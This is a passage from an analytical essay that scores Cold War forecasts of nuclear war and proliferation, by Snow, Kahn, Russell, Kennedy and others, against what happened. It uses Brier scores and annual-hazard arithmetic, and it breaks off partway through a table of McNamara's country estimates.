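# Cold War forecasts of nuclear war and nuclear spread, scored against what happened

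## The nuclear outcome and how a forecast is scored

Most Cold War nuclear forecasts were about whether anyone would use nuclear weapons again or how many states would acquire them. Scientists, presidents, intelligence agencies and academic strategists made them, and the famous ones were grim. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said that if the arms race went on, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

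Neither thing happened. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a Brookings Institution survey, reviewed six decades of projections about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. It found that the projections were, on the whole, far more pessimistic than events, and that independent experts overestimated proliferation more than intelligence agencies did. People explain the gap in different ways. The forecasters may have been alarmists, their warnings may have moved governments to prevent what they warned of, or the world may have been lucky. Some people now cite the misses as a reason to discount forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence. But Yusuf describes the errors in words rather than numbers, and "far more pessimistic" is too imprecise to support that argument. How wrong a forecast was depends on exactly what happened and on how the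 forecast is scored, and both need more care than they usually get.

### Use in war

The only wartime uses of nuclear weapons came in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and, three days later, Nagasaki. *Nuclear Weapons*, a page on the research and statistics website Our World in Data, puts the number of people killed by the two bombs at between 110,000 and 210,000. It also lists more than a dozen later close calls, some accidental and some deliberate, none of which ended in a nuclear explosion. Most of that list comes from one by the philosopher Toby Ord.

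That record still held in late 2026, though people were publicly discussing a US nuclear strike on Iran. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February. One site linked to Iran's nuclear programme, Pickaxe Mountain, is by some estimates as much as 100 metres underground, probably too deep for the largest conventional bombs to reach. In mid-October President Trump told an interviewer that he would not use a nuclear weapon in the war, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor, *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). Two weeks later the commentator Tucker Carlson claimed, without evidence, that a nuclear strike might be days away, and the White House replied that he had no insight into its planning. In *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like*, Cook (2026) considered a nuclear strike very unlikely and noted that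 it would be the first since 1945.

### The nuclear states

It is harder to tell whether a state owns a nuclear bomb than whether one has destroyed a city, because several states have kept quiet about what they have and scholars disagree on what to look for. Hymans (2010) explains in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?* that analysts traditionally drew the line at a state's first nuclear test, but were increasingly looking at whether it had gathered enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that drives the explosion, for a bomb. In Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, the criterion is instead a nuclear device together with a means of delivering it, so a test is neither sufficient nor necessary. A fourth criterion is whether the government has announced that it has the bomb.

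Here, a nuclear state is one that has at least one working nuclear weapon, whether or not it has tested or declared it. Dating states by their first test or declaration instead would hardly matter for the first five, but it can move the date by a decade or more for the others. The test years below come from *Proliferation, Nuclear*, an encyclopedia entry by Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons. The possession dates for Israel through Pakistan come from *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”* by the political scientists Jo and Gartzke (2006).

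| State | First test | First weapon | What the date depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1945 | Little: the rules agree |
| Soviet Union (Russia from 1991) | 1949 | 1949 | Little |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1952 | Little |
| France | 1960 | 1960 | Little |
| China | 1964 | 1964 | Little |
| Israel | None confirmed | 1966 | Possession only. The historian Avner Cohen says 1967. Israel has never declared its weapons |
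| India | 1974 | 1988 | Test or possession: 14 years apart. Declared in 1998 |
| South Africa | None confirmed | 1979 | Possession only; some accounts give a date as late as 1982. No weapons left by July 1991 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 1987 | Test or possession: 11 years apart. Declared in 1998 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2006 | Declared in February 2005, before any test |

India's acquisition of nuclear weapons is hard to date because it exploded a device in 1974 but, in Jo and Gartzke's account, held back from making weapons until 1988, when it had components ready for quick assembly. Their date for Israel also rests on components being ready to assemble. Their date for Pakistan rests on weaker evidence, a strong hint in 1987 from Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in its bomb programme, that the country had the capability. South Africa is the only state to have built its own weapons and then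 dismantled all of them. President de Klerk ordered the dismantling in February 1990, and the country had no weapons left when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That 1970 agreement commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

These dates give the following counts.

| Year | Possession | Tests only | Open declaration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 1975 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
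| 1985 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 1995 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Late 2026 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Both counts for 1975 are six, but the first includes Israel and not India, and the second includes India and not Israel. If India's bomb is dated from its 1974 test, the possession figures rise to seven for 1975 and eight for 1985.

The 2026 figure of nine nuclear-armed states is firm. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, list the ten states in the first table except South Africa. They estimate that the nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, down from a peak of more than 60,000 in 1986. The headline of Euronews' *9 دول وأكثر من 12 ألف رأس نووي* (2026), from 9 November, gives the same number of states. Nine is also the highest total ever. By Jo and Gartzke's dates, the world first reached it in 1988, fell to eight when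 South Africa disarmed, and returned to nine when North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

Some states belong on none of these lists. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, some of its nuclear weapons were left in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Our World in Data leaves the three out because they never had operational control of the weapons, though the scholar Ariel Levite has classed them as states that attained the bomb and gave it up. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey host American weapons, and Belarus now hosts Russian ones, but the host countries do not own them. Iran is a threshold state, meaning that outsiders judge it able, or nearly able, to build a nuclear weapon, but it has not built one. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, by Levite and Dalton, quotes the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz describing Iran in those terms.

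The choice of counting rule hardly affects how we judge forecasts of the total number of nuclear states. The strictest and loosest rules differ by at most three states in any of these years, and no rule raises the count from six or seven to Kennedy's 15. But the rule can determine whether a forecast about a single country was right. An analyst who said in 1970 that India would have the bomb by 1980 was right if a nuclear test is enough to count, but wrong if the rule requires a weapon.

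Many more states explored nuclear weapons than acquired them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found that some 31 countries had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired deliverable weapons. Jo and Gartzke, who use their own definition of a programme, list 21. So the forecasters who thought many governments were interested in nuclear weapons were right.

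### What makes a forecast scorable

Scoring a forecast requires an event that a stranger could recognise, a deadline, a probability, and a clear statement of any conditions. Few Cold War forecasts had all of these.

The American intelligence forecast of the first Soviet bomb comes fairly close to being one that can be scored, because its event and dates are clear. Yusuf reports that in 1948 analysts put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. They repeated the projection in a report issued five days before the Soviet test of August 1949. "Earliest possible" implies a probability near zero for anything sooner, so the forecast was clearly wrong. It erred on the side of complacency, although people usually tell this history as one of alarm. "Most probable" is harder to score, since it could mean 80% or merely that no other year looked likelier.

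Without a deadline, a forecast that nuclear weapons will be used can never be proved wrong, and a forecast that they won't be used can never be proved right. In 1983 the American scholar Michael Mandelbaum predicted that the superpowers would go on deterring each other and would not use their weapons. He has been right for more than forty years, but his forecast could still fail.

Missing probabilities are a bigger problem, because words such as "may" and "possible" fit any outcome. Ceilings cause similar trouble, because any lower number fits them. In 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint forecast of the US intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961. It had four. The estimate was a blunder as a guide to policy, but four does lie within "up to 500". Scoring it requires deciding what number its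 readers would have taken from it, and fair-minded people can disagree about that.

A conditional forecast says what will happen if a stated condition holds, so it can't be scored if the condition fails. When the condition is loosely worded, it can be hard to tell whether it held. Suppose a forecast said that war would come unless the great powers disarmed. Arsenals kept growing until 1986, so the condition held, and the forecast was wrong for any deadline before then. But if the forecast had said "agree to limit their weapons" instead of "disarm", it couldn't be scored for deadlines after 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first such limits.

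### Four events that go by one name

"Nuclear war" and "the bombs going off" can stand for at least four different events, with very different chances of happening.

1. An accidental nuclear detonation: a weapon explodes with a nuclear yield although nobody with authority ordered it. The conventional explosives inside nuclear bombs have gone off in accidents, as they did when an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain in 1966, but there is no known case of an accidental nuclear explosion.
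2. One use in war: a state deliberately explodes at least one nuclear weapon against an enemy. This happened twice in August 1945 and has not happened since.
3. A nuclear war between nuclear states: both sides own nuclear weapons, and at least one side uses them. This has never happened. The word "nuclear" in front of "war" matters here, because nuclear states have fought each other with ordinary weapons, as India and Pakistan did in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999.
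4. The end of civilisation: a nuclear war so large that organised society does not recover from it, whether through the explosions themselves or through the failure of harvests afterwards.

Every case of the fourth event would almost certainly be a case of the third, and every case of the third is a case of the second, so the probabilities must fall from the second event to the fourth. An American nuclear strike on Pickaxe Mountain would be the second event but not the third, because Iran has no nuclear weapon to retaliate with. It would end the record of non-use that began in 1945, but civilisation would very probably survive. A forecaster could therefore have said, without contradiction, that one more use in war was likely and that the end of civilisation was very unlikely. If a later writer quotes only the first half and compares it with the survival of the human race, the forecast looks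 much worse than it was. The accidental detonation is not part of this sequence. It could start a war, or it could kill people nearby without leading to one.

### Scores, calibration and single misses

Once a forecast has an event, a deadline and a probability, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

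Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast in 1960 whether a nuclear weapon would be used in war by 1970. One was certain it would, one gave it a 30% chance and one gave it 5%. None was used, so the middle column shows their scores.

| Forecast | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (100%) | 1.0 | 0 |
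| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Squaring penalizes large errors heavily and also rewards honesty. Let *q* be the true chance of the event and *p* the probability that the forecaster states. The average score over many such cases is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term is due to chance.

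In a single case, a worse forecast can outscore a better one by chance. If the true risk of nuclear use in the 1960s was 30%, a forecaster who said 30% was exactly right but scored 0.09, while one who said 0% scored a perfect zero. Over many such decades the accurate forecaster would average 0.21 and the other 0.30, but only one such decade can be scored.

That is why forecasters also care about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives many events a 30% chance, about three in ten of them happen. One can check a weather forecaster's calibration within a year or so, but there is no such check for forecasts of nuclear war. Gathering more forecasters does not help much, because fifty strategists who all predicted the same war by 1970 supply only one outcome between them.

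The absence of war by 1970 disproved any forecast that war by then was certain, but it only weakly favoured a 5% forecast over a 30% one. The 5% forecast implied a 95% chance of no war and the 30% forecast a 70% chance, a ratio of about 1.36 to 1. A reader who had thought the two equally credible in 1960 should have put about 58% on the lower one in 1970. Ten independent events that were each given a 30% chance and never happened would be stronger evidence against the forecasts, because if the 30% were right, the chance of such a run would be less than 3%.

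## Forecasts that nuclear weapons were bound to be used

C. P. Snow made his forecast in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1960. Snow, who had trained as a scientist and then spent 20 years as a British official, argued that scientists cannot simply make the tools and leave the consequences to politicians. He said that scientists know some things more directly than other people do, and so have a duty to say them, even if it makes them unpopular. Nuclear weapons were his main example. He therefore presented his forecast, which turned out to be wrong, as knowledge rather than a guess.

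### Snow's argument

Snow first argued that plutonium is relatively easy to make. He said physical scientists know this from experience, well enough to work out how many people a state needs to arm itself. He thought it would take "a dozen or more states" perhaps six years to do so, but added that even the best-informed people always overestimate these periods. The first Soviet bomb supported him, since American analysts had thought 1953 the most likely date and it came in 1949. But experts had also underestimated how long nuclear technology would take to develop. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960), in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards*, pointed out that people had expected nuclear reactors to develop much faster after the war than they did.

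Snow next argued that if enough states make enough of these weapons, some of them are going to blow up. He called this a "statistical truth" and treated it as no less certain than the engineering. He thought it made no difference whether the cause was accident, folly or madness.

He then said the nuclear powers had a choice. They could accept limits on nuclear arms, starting "just as a token" with an agreement to stop testing them. That carried some risk, because nobody could guarantee that the other side would comply. Without that agreement, the arms race would accelerate and other countries would join it. Snow called it a certainty that China and several other states would then have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and that within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off".

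People who quote the forecast usually drop the condition. The political scientist John Mueller (2018), in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, reports that Snow called it a certainty that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years, and leaves out the "if". Mueller also puts the line in a list with predictions of world war, so it is easy to take it for one. But Snow was predicting explosions. One accidental nuclear detonation at an airfield would have proved him right, and so would one bomb on one city, even if no war between nuclear states had followed. (He can't have meant tests, since he called the outcome a disaster.)

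He also based his forecast that several states would build nuclear bombs on an engineering estimate that a dozen could do so in six years. An estimate of how long a bomb takes to build is little help in predicting whether a government will order one.

### How Snow did

The deadlines fell at the end of 1966 and the end of 1970. Snow was right about China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, less than four years after the speech. He was wrong about "several other states". France had already tested a bomb in February 1960, before he spoke, and the only other newcomer was Israel, which got its first weapon in 1966 or 1967, depending on the historian. One could still count France, because it had only just begun testing and hardly had a stock when Snow spoke. Even then, and with the earlier date for Israel, only two states besides China would qualify.

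No nuclear weapon went off by accident or in war before the end of 1970. In January 1968, two years after the crash at Palomares, another American bomber crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off. Both accidents scattered plutonium, but neither caused a nuclear explosion. They don't bear out Snow's forecast that bombs would blow up by accident, because he was warning of nuclear explosions. The bombs were also American, so the accidents had nothing to do with the spread of weapons to new states.

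Snow's certainty therefore gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The only remaining defence is that the condition he set was not met, in which case his forecast cannot be scored.

Snow's condition was that there would be "no agreement on tests". When he spoke, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were observing an informal pause, but France was not. The United States had suspended its tests in October 1958, as Kahn noted. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. In August 1963, more than seven years before Snow's second deadline, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The treaty was an agreement on tests, so Snow's condition, taken literally, was not met.

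In substance, though, most of it held. Snow had asked for the tests to stop, as a first step towards limits on the weapons themselves. Instead, the superpowers moved their tests underground, and both carried out more after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign. The number of warheads worldwide grew from roughly 20,000 in 1960 to nearly 40,000 in 1970. Snow gave no reason to think that testing a bomb underground made it less likely to go off. He thought the danger came from the number of weapons, which nearly doubled, and the number of states that held them, which hardly rose.

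On balance the forecast of explosions failed. A defender can argue that Snow's exact words still hold, but must then accept that a treaty which left the arms race running was enough to remove the certainty of disaster. If so, the disaster can't have been very certain. Whether the treaty prevented anything is a separate question.

### Certain eventually, but by when?

Snow's statistical premise is close to a truism. If something has a fixed chance of happening every year, it will almost certainly happen eventually. But this doesn't imply that it will happen within ten years, and that deadline is the part of his forecast that failed.

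The quantity that matters is the annual hazard, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is *h* every year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So

chance of the event within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

For an explosion to be 95% likely within ten years, the chance of ten years without one must be 5%. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.74, so the chance of an explosion has to be about 26% each year. For an explosion to be 99% likely, the yearly chance would have to be about 37%.

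| Annual hazard | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 40 years | Years until the chance reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 298 |
| 2% | 18% | 55% | 148 |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | 28 |
| 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 10 |

An explosion is eventually certain in all four rows, but only the hazard in the last row is high enough to support Snow's claim about 1970. He gave no evidence for a hazard that high, and his knowledge of plutonium production was not evidence for one.

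Kahn, writing in the same year, was more careful. He listed five ways a nuclear war could start: by accident, through threats that each side thought the other would give in to, by deliberate calculation, by escalation from a smaller conflict, or because a third country dragged the superpowers in. He ranked accident as the most likely, but only because he thought the others were even less probable. He wrote that nobody could realistically estimate the chance of accidental war, and that it would be hard to convince him it was above 1 in 10 a year. But he considered even 1 in 100 unacceptable, because a risk that size would eventually lead to war if it continued.

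Snow's deadline therefore required an annual risk more than twice the highest figure Kahn found believable. The comparison is inexact, because one stray detonation would have fulfilled Snow's forecast, while Kahn meant a war. Still, Kahn was right that a modest annual risk can be intolerable without making disaster likely in the next decade. The person introducing him in the recorded lecture *Herman Kahn: The Year 2000* credited him with a similar point, that a risk of 1 in 50 adds up to a 50% chance of nuclear war by 2000. At 2% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after about 34 years, so the arithmetic is right for someone speaking in the mid-1960s.

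Even in the long run, the event is certain only if the hazard doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose it starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth of its value every year as governments improve their safeguards. The chance that the event ever happens is then only about 18%. Kahn allowed for this when he compared a world of many nuclear states to a ball balanced on an upturned cup, which can survive small knocks but will eventually meet a large one. He wrote that the ball was almost certain to fall "barring a major change in the situation".

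Snow's argument is stronger if it counts weapons instead of years. During the 1960s the world had, very roughly, 30,000 warheads at a time, or 300,000 warhead-years over the decade. If each warhead had an independent chance of just 1 in 100,000 a year of exploding by accident, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion in ten years would have been about 95%. That makes Snow's forecast look much less foolish, since 1 in 100,000 is a demanding safety standard for any machine. But he would have needed to know the true accident rate, which nobody could have learned by thinking about statistics. If it was 1 in 10 million, the chance over the decade was only 3%.

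This version works only for accidents, so the cause of a war does matter. Other wars start because governments decide to fight, and that risk depends more on how many governments have the bomb and how they behave than on whether one of them has 5,000 warheads or 10,000. Each new nuclear state may not add the same amount of risk, either. Kahn thought that Egypt and Israel would both act more cautiously if they had atomic weapons, though this might delay an attack by only a year or two. He suspected that sober analysts were underestimating the dangers of a world with many nuclear states, but he did not think arithmetic alone could settle the matter.

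### Kahn's escape clauses

People also quote Kahn as a prophet of doom. In the best known of his gloomy sentences, which Mueller quotes, he called it "most unlikely" that humanity could cope with decades of an uncontrolled arms race. In his 1960 essay, he wrote that the world needed arms control if it was to reach 1975 without a major catastrophe.

This forecast can't be scored because Kahn defined arms control so broadly. He included implicit as well as explicit measures, and ones that a country took on its own as well as ones it agreed with others. By that standard there was plenty of arms control before 1975. The superpowers signed the test ban, set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and agreed their first limits on missiles in 1972. Even a government that quietly made its own bombers harder to launch by mistake would count. The forecast's condition therefore failed, and it is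 hard to imagine how it could have been met unless nobody showed any restraint at all.

The "most unlikely" version does a little worse. The superpowers raced from 1949 to 1972 with no agreed limit on the size of their arsenals, and did not fight a nuclear war in those 23 years. But "decades" could mean two or five, and "uncontrolled" raises the same problem as before.

*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, includes two more forecasts with rough dates. In 1960 Kahn feared a "cataclysm" by 2000, and perhaps as early as 1965, unless people thought more clearly about nuclear weapons. His book offered to help them do so, but no outsider could check whether that condition was met. In 1962 he guessed that the world's equilibrium would last "a small number of decades", an estimate he called undocumented. Someone who scored this forecast on its wording might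 well mark it correct, because the Cold War order collapsed about three decades later, though without a nuclear war.

Kahn didn't think war was inevitable. In 1962 he warned his readers against assuming the worst, because it leads to defeatism. In the same book he complained about people who "want to make the choice one between a risk and the certainty of disaster", so that, as sane men, they need no longer hesitate. He was probably answering Snow, who had used very similar words: "Between a risk and a certainty, a sane man does not hesitate." Kahn's objection holds up well. Snow used the word "certainty" to end the argument about whether to accept the risks of a treaty. If he had said 30%, his audience would have had to weigh the two risks against each other, though they might still have decided he was right about the treaty.

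### Forecasts that left out what happened

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell made a forecast with a firm deadline. One of three things would happen before the end of the twentieth century, he wrote, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs":

- the end of human life, and perhaps of all life on the planet;
- a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population;
- a single world government with a monopoly of all the major weapons of war.

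Mueller dates the passage to 1951, but UnHerd (2021), a British online magazine, dates it to 1950 and identifies the essay as "The Future of Mankind", which Russell included in his 1950 collection *Unpopular Essays*. The earlier date is therefore correct, but this doesn't change the forecast's score.

None of the three had happened by the end of 2000, so Russell was wrong. Stefan Schubert, an Oxford researcher whose post prompted the UnHerd article, called the prediction "quite wrong". Russell gave no probability, but his phrase "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" suggests at least 90%, which would give a Brier score of 0.81 or more.

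The proviso would excuse Russell's forecast only if what happened was quite unforeseeable. Several states kept nuclear weapons for half a century without using them on each other, and Winston Churchill had described that possibility by 1955. He said nuclear deterrence might bring stability, so that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror". Since Churchill could foresee the outcome within five years of Russell's essay, it can't have been all that unforeseeable.

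The passage isn't a forecast of nuclear war, though, because Russell offered one peaceful outcome along with two terrible ones and did not say how likely each was. World government also seemed less eccentric then than it does now. Kahn, who had little in common with Russell politically, wrote in 1960 that the century would probably not see a disarmed world but might see a world government or something equivalent. The route he thought most probable was a war that left one superpower dominant. Russell's mistake was to assume that the situation of 1950 couldn't last.

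Russell gave a reason for thinking so in 1959, in a passage that Kahn quotes. He compared the superpowers to two young men who drive their cars straight at each other, with the first to swerve losing. A country that is never willing to risk war will lose every negotiation, so both sides have a motive to keep going. Kahn agreed that the game could end in disaster. But he thought Russell had ignored the diplomats, whose job is largely to prevent such crises, and the fact that most bargains give both sides something.

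In *The Fate of the Earth*, the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) offered a similar choice. Most of what he is remembered for is his description of what a full-scale nuclear war would do to the world, which does not depend on how likely the war was. His forecast comes at the end. As Mueller quotes him, humanity would soon choose either to "sink into the final coma and end it all" or to wake up and rid the earth of nuclear weapons.

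Schell expected abolition. He attached the words "as I trust and believe" to that second possibility, though writers who list him among the prophets of doom tend to overlook them. Abolition hasn't happened either, although the world has far fewer warheads than it had then. He set no date except "soon", so he could still be right, but after 44 years he was wrong on any ordinary reading, mostly by being too hopeful. Kahn dismissed this way of framing the issue. In the posthumous *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* (1984), he listed the idea that mankind must halt the arms race to achieve its redemption among those that people should drop from the debate, and he named Schell as its recent popularizer.

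Russell and Schell made the same error 32 years apart. Both thought the present was too unstable to continue and listed the ways it could end, but neither list included governments muddling through for decades. Kahn also doubted that muddling through would work indefinitely, but his forecast was safer because it set no deadline.

### Forecasts without a date

According to Mueller, Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Morgenthau was a founder of realism, the school of international relations that explains world politics by the struggle of states for power.

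Unlike Snow and Kahn, Morgenthau attached no condition to his forecast. He said that heeding the warning would make no difference, so the forecast can't be excused on the grounds that people heeded it. But he gave no date, so the absence of nuclear war so far doesn't strictly refute him. In 1979 a strategic nuclear war would naturally have meant one between the United States and the Soviet Union, and on that reading he was plainly wrong, because the Soviet Union ceased to exist in 1991 before any such war took place. If he meant any large nuclear war between any states, nobody can score the forecast, although each decade without one makes it less believable.

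Russell's later warnings had the same defect. In *The Last Essay*, in 1967, he described the death of nearly everyone in a great city, then famine in the countryside, and finally silence. He said some such end was inevitable if the great powers continued their present policies. Unlike his 1950 forecast, this one had no deadline, and the policies arguably changed when the superpowers began to limit their missiles in 1972.

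*Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) reports two less famous but more useful forecasts. In one, made before China had the bomb, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China got it. Unusually, this forecast's condition was fully met, when China got the bomb in 1964. The forecast set no deadline, so it hasn't strictly been proved wrong, but more than sixty years without nuclear war are good evidence against it.

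The other came from a scientist who said in 1974 that people would have to get used to a nuclear explosion that killed many people "once every four or five years". Because this forecast gives a rate, it can be tested without a deadline. At one explosion every five years, there should have been about ten by 2024, but there were none. If such explosions occurred at random at that average rate, the chance of none in fifty years would be about 1 in 22,000. Almost nobody quotes this forecast, but the evidence refutes it more clearly than any other forecast of explosions.

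### The forecasts scored

A verdict of "cannot be scored" is no credit to the forecaster.

| Forecaster and year | What would happen | Deadline | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | End of 2000 | Nothing "quite unforeseeable" occurs | Wrong |
| Kahn, 1960 | A major catastrophe | 1975 | No arms control, even informal | Cannot be scored: the condition failed |
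| Kahn, as Mueller quotes him | The world probably fails to live with the arms race | "Decades" | The race stays uncontrolled | Cannot be scored: vague deadline and condition |
| Snow, 1960 | China and several other states have a stock of bombs | End of 1966 | No agreement on tests; the arms race accelerates | Right about China, wrong about "several" |
| Snow, 1960 | Some of the bombs go off | End of 1970 | The same | Wrong in substance; cannot be scored if the 1963 treaty counts |
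| CIA director, before October 1964 | Nuclear war "almost inevitable" | None | China gets the bomb (it did) | Cannot be scored, but looks poor |
| Russell, 1967 | Death on a scale that ends in silence | None | The great powers keep their policies | Cannot be scored |
| A scientist, 1974 | A deadly nuclear explosion every four or five years | None needed | None | Wrong |
| Morgenthau, 1979 | A strategic nuclear war | None | None | Cannot be scored; wrong if he meant a US–Soviet war |
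| Schell, 1982 | Extinction or, as he expected, abolition | "Soon" | None | Wrong on any ordinary reading of "soon" |

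## Forecasts of how many states would have the bomb

Forecasts of proliferation are easier to score than forecasts of nuclear war because many give a number and a year, some name the countries, and a forecast can be wrong by a little or a lot. John F. Kennedy made the two most famous ones less than three years apart, and people often conflate them. His 1960 forecast was firmer than his 1963 one and more clearly wrong.

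### Kennedy's two forecasts

During the third televised debate of the 1960 presidential campaign, a reporter asked Kennedy whether he saw room for new initiatives on nuclear disarmament. Kennedy (1960), in *Debate with Richard Nixon in New York and Los Angeles*, replied that because of new inventions, which he did not name, there were signs that "ten, fifteen, or twenty nations will have a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964, including China.

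He was right about China, which tested its first bomb in October 1964, less than three months before his deadline, but he overestimated the total. Four states had nuclear weapons when he spoke (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France), and five had them at the end of 1964, which was half his lowest figure.

Kennedy's forecast is hard to defend even if "nuclear capacity" meant the ability to build a bomb rather than the bomb itself. In 1963 the US intelligence agencies thought that eight countries, besides the four that already had the bomb, had the resources to arm themselves within a decade. That would make twelve, but by the early 1970s, and Kennedy was talking about 1964. He was also a candidate making a case against the incumbent government, and he went on to complain that fewer than a hundred people in the federal government were working on disarmament.

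In March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban after years of failed talks in Geneva. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said that his hopes were "somewhat dimmed" but that he kept trying because the alternative haunted him: "unless we are successful, there may be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4" by 1970. He thought there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. He also saw a "possibility" that a president in the 1970s would have to deal with a world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

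The words "instead of 4" show that Kennedy was counting all nuclear states, including the four that already existed. Later accounts often treat his figures as counts of new states. Yusuf writes that he predicted 15 to 25 "new nuclear states", and also reports the 1960 remark as referring to China and 10 to 20 other nations, although Kennedy had included China in his figure. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that 15 to 25 states "might obtain" nuclear weapons, which is easy to read the same way. This error makes Kennedy's forecast look less accurate than it was, since 25 new states would have meant 29 in all.

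| Forecast for | Kennedy's total | Actual total | New states he implied | New states that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 (made in 1960) | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 | 6 to 16 | 1 |
| 1970 (made in 1963) | 10 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 1975 (made in 1963) | 15 or 20 | 6 | 11 to 16 | 2 |
| Some time in the 1970s (made in 1963) | 15, 20 or 25 | 7 at most | 11 to 21 | 3 |

The actual totals count states that possessed a weapon. Counting India from its 1974 test would hardly help him.

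Kennedy's 1963 figures were bad if they were his best guesses, but he said only that they "may" come true and never said how likely he thought that was. Someone who gave ten nuclear states by 1970 a 20% chance would have earned a respectable Brier score of 0.04, while someone who gave it 80% would have scored 0.64. Kennedy said the prospect haunted him, but he could have feared it greatly without thinking it probable.

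He also made his forecast conditional on whether the United States was "successful", meaning whether it got a treaty at Geneva, where the two sides were arguing about how many inspections a ban on all tests would need. They never agreed, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August still allowed tests underground, so Kennedy got part of what he had asked for. Burr and Montford report that some of his advisers doubted whether such a treaty could check proliferation but thought it "worth a try" (*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, 2003). Kennedy did not treat the matter as settled. In an address that July, the day after negotiators finished the treaty, he asked Americans to imagine nuclear weapons "in so many hands" (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003).

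The condition is also a weak excuse because a test ban might not have done much to stop proliferation. Burr and Montford note that in February 1963, analysts at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that a ban would not significantly impede proliferation, though it would improve the chances of other measures that might. If they were right, success at Geneva would not by itself have kept the number of nuclear states to six instead of 15 or 20. The 1963 forecast was too high on any reading that allows it to be scored, but it was a hedged warning, whereas the 1960 forecast had no condition and used the word "will".

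### McNamara's eight countries

According to Lavoy, Kennedy based his 1963 warning on a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had sent him the month before. McNamara thought that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: Australia, China, India, Israel, Japan, South Africa, Sweden and West Germany. He thought many others might follow, because the cost of a bomb could fall by a factor of two to five.

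The memorandum can't be the whole explanation, since Kennedy had used similar figures in 1960, before McNamara took office. It was also less alarming than what Kennedy told the public. Eight new nuclear states would have brought the total to twelve by 1973. To reach Kennedy's 15 or 20 by 1975, another three to eight would have had to get the bomb in two years.

Two of the eight states McNamara named had the bomb within the decade: China in 1964 and Israel in 1966 or 1967. South Africa followed in 1979. India tested a device in 1974, a year after the deadline, and had a weapon by 1988. The other four never built one. No country outside his list acquired nuclear weapons before 1973.

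His detailed table did much better than the list. He estimated how soon each country could test a bomb and rated how much it wanted one. The middle columns below give his ratings, as Lavoy reproduces them. The fourth column gives the intelligence agencies' judgments four months later, from the CIA's National Intelligence Estimate *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963).

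| Country | Years to first test (McNamara) | Motivation (McNamara) | The agencies in June 1963 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Test in 1964, probably late, or after | Tested October 1964 |
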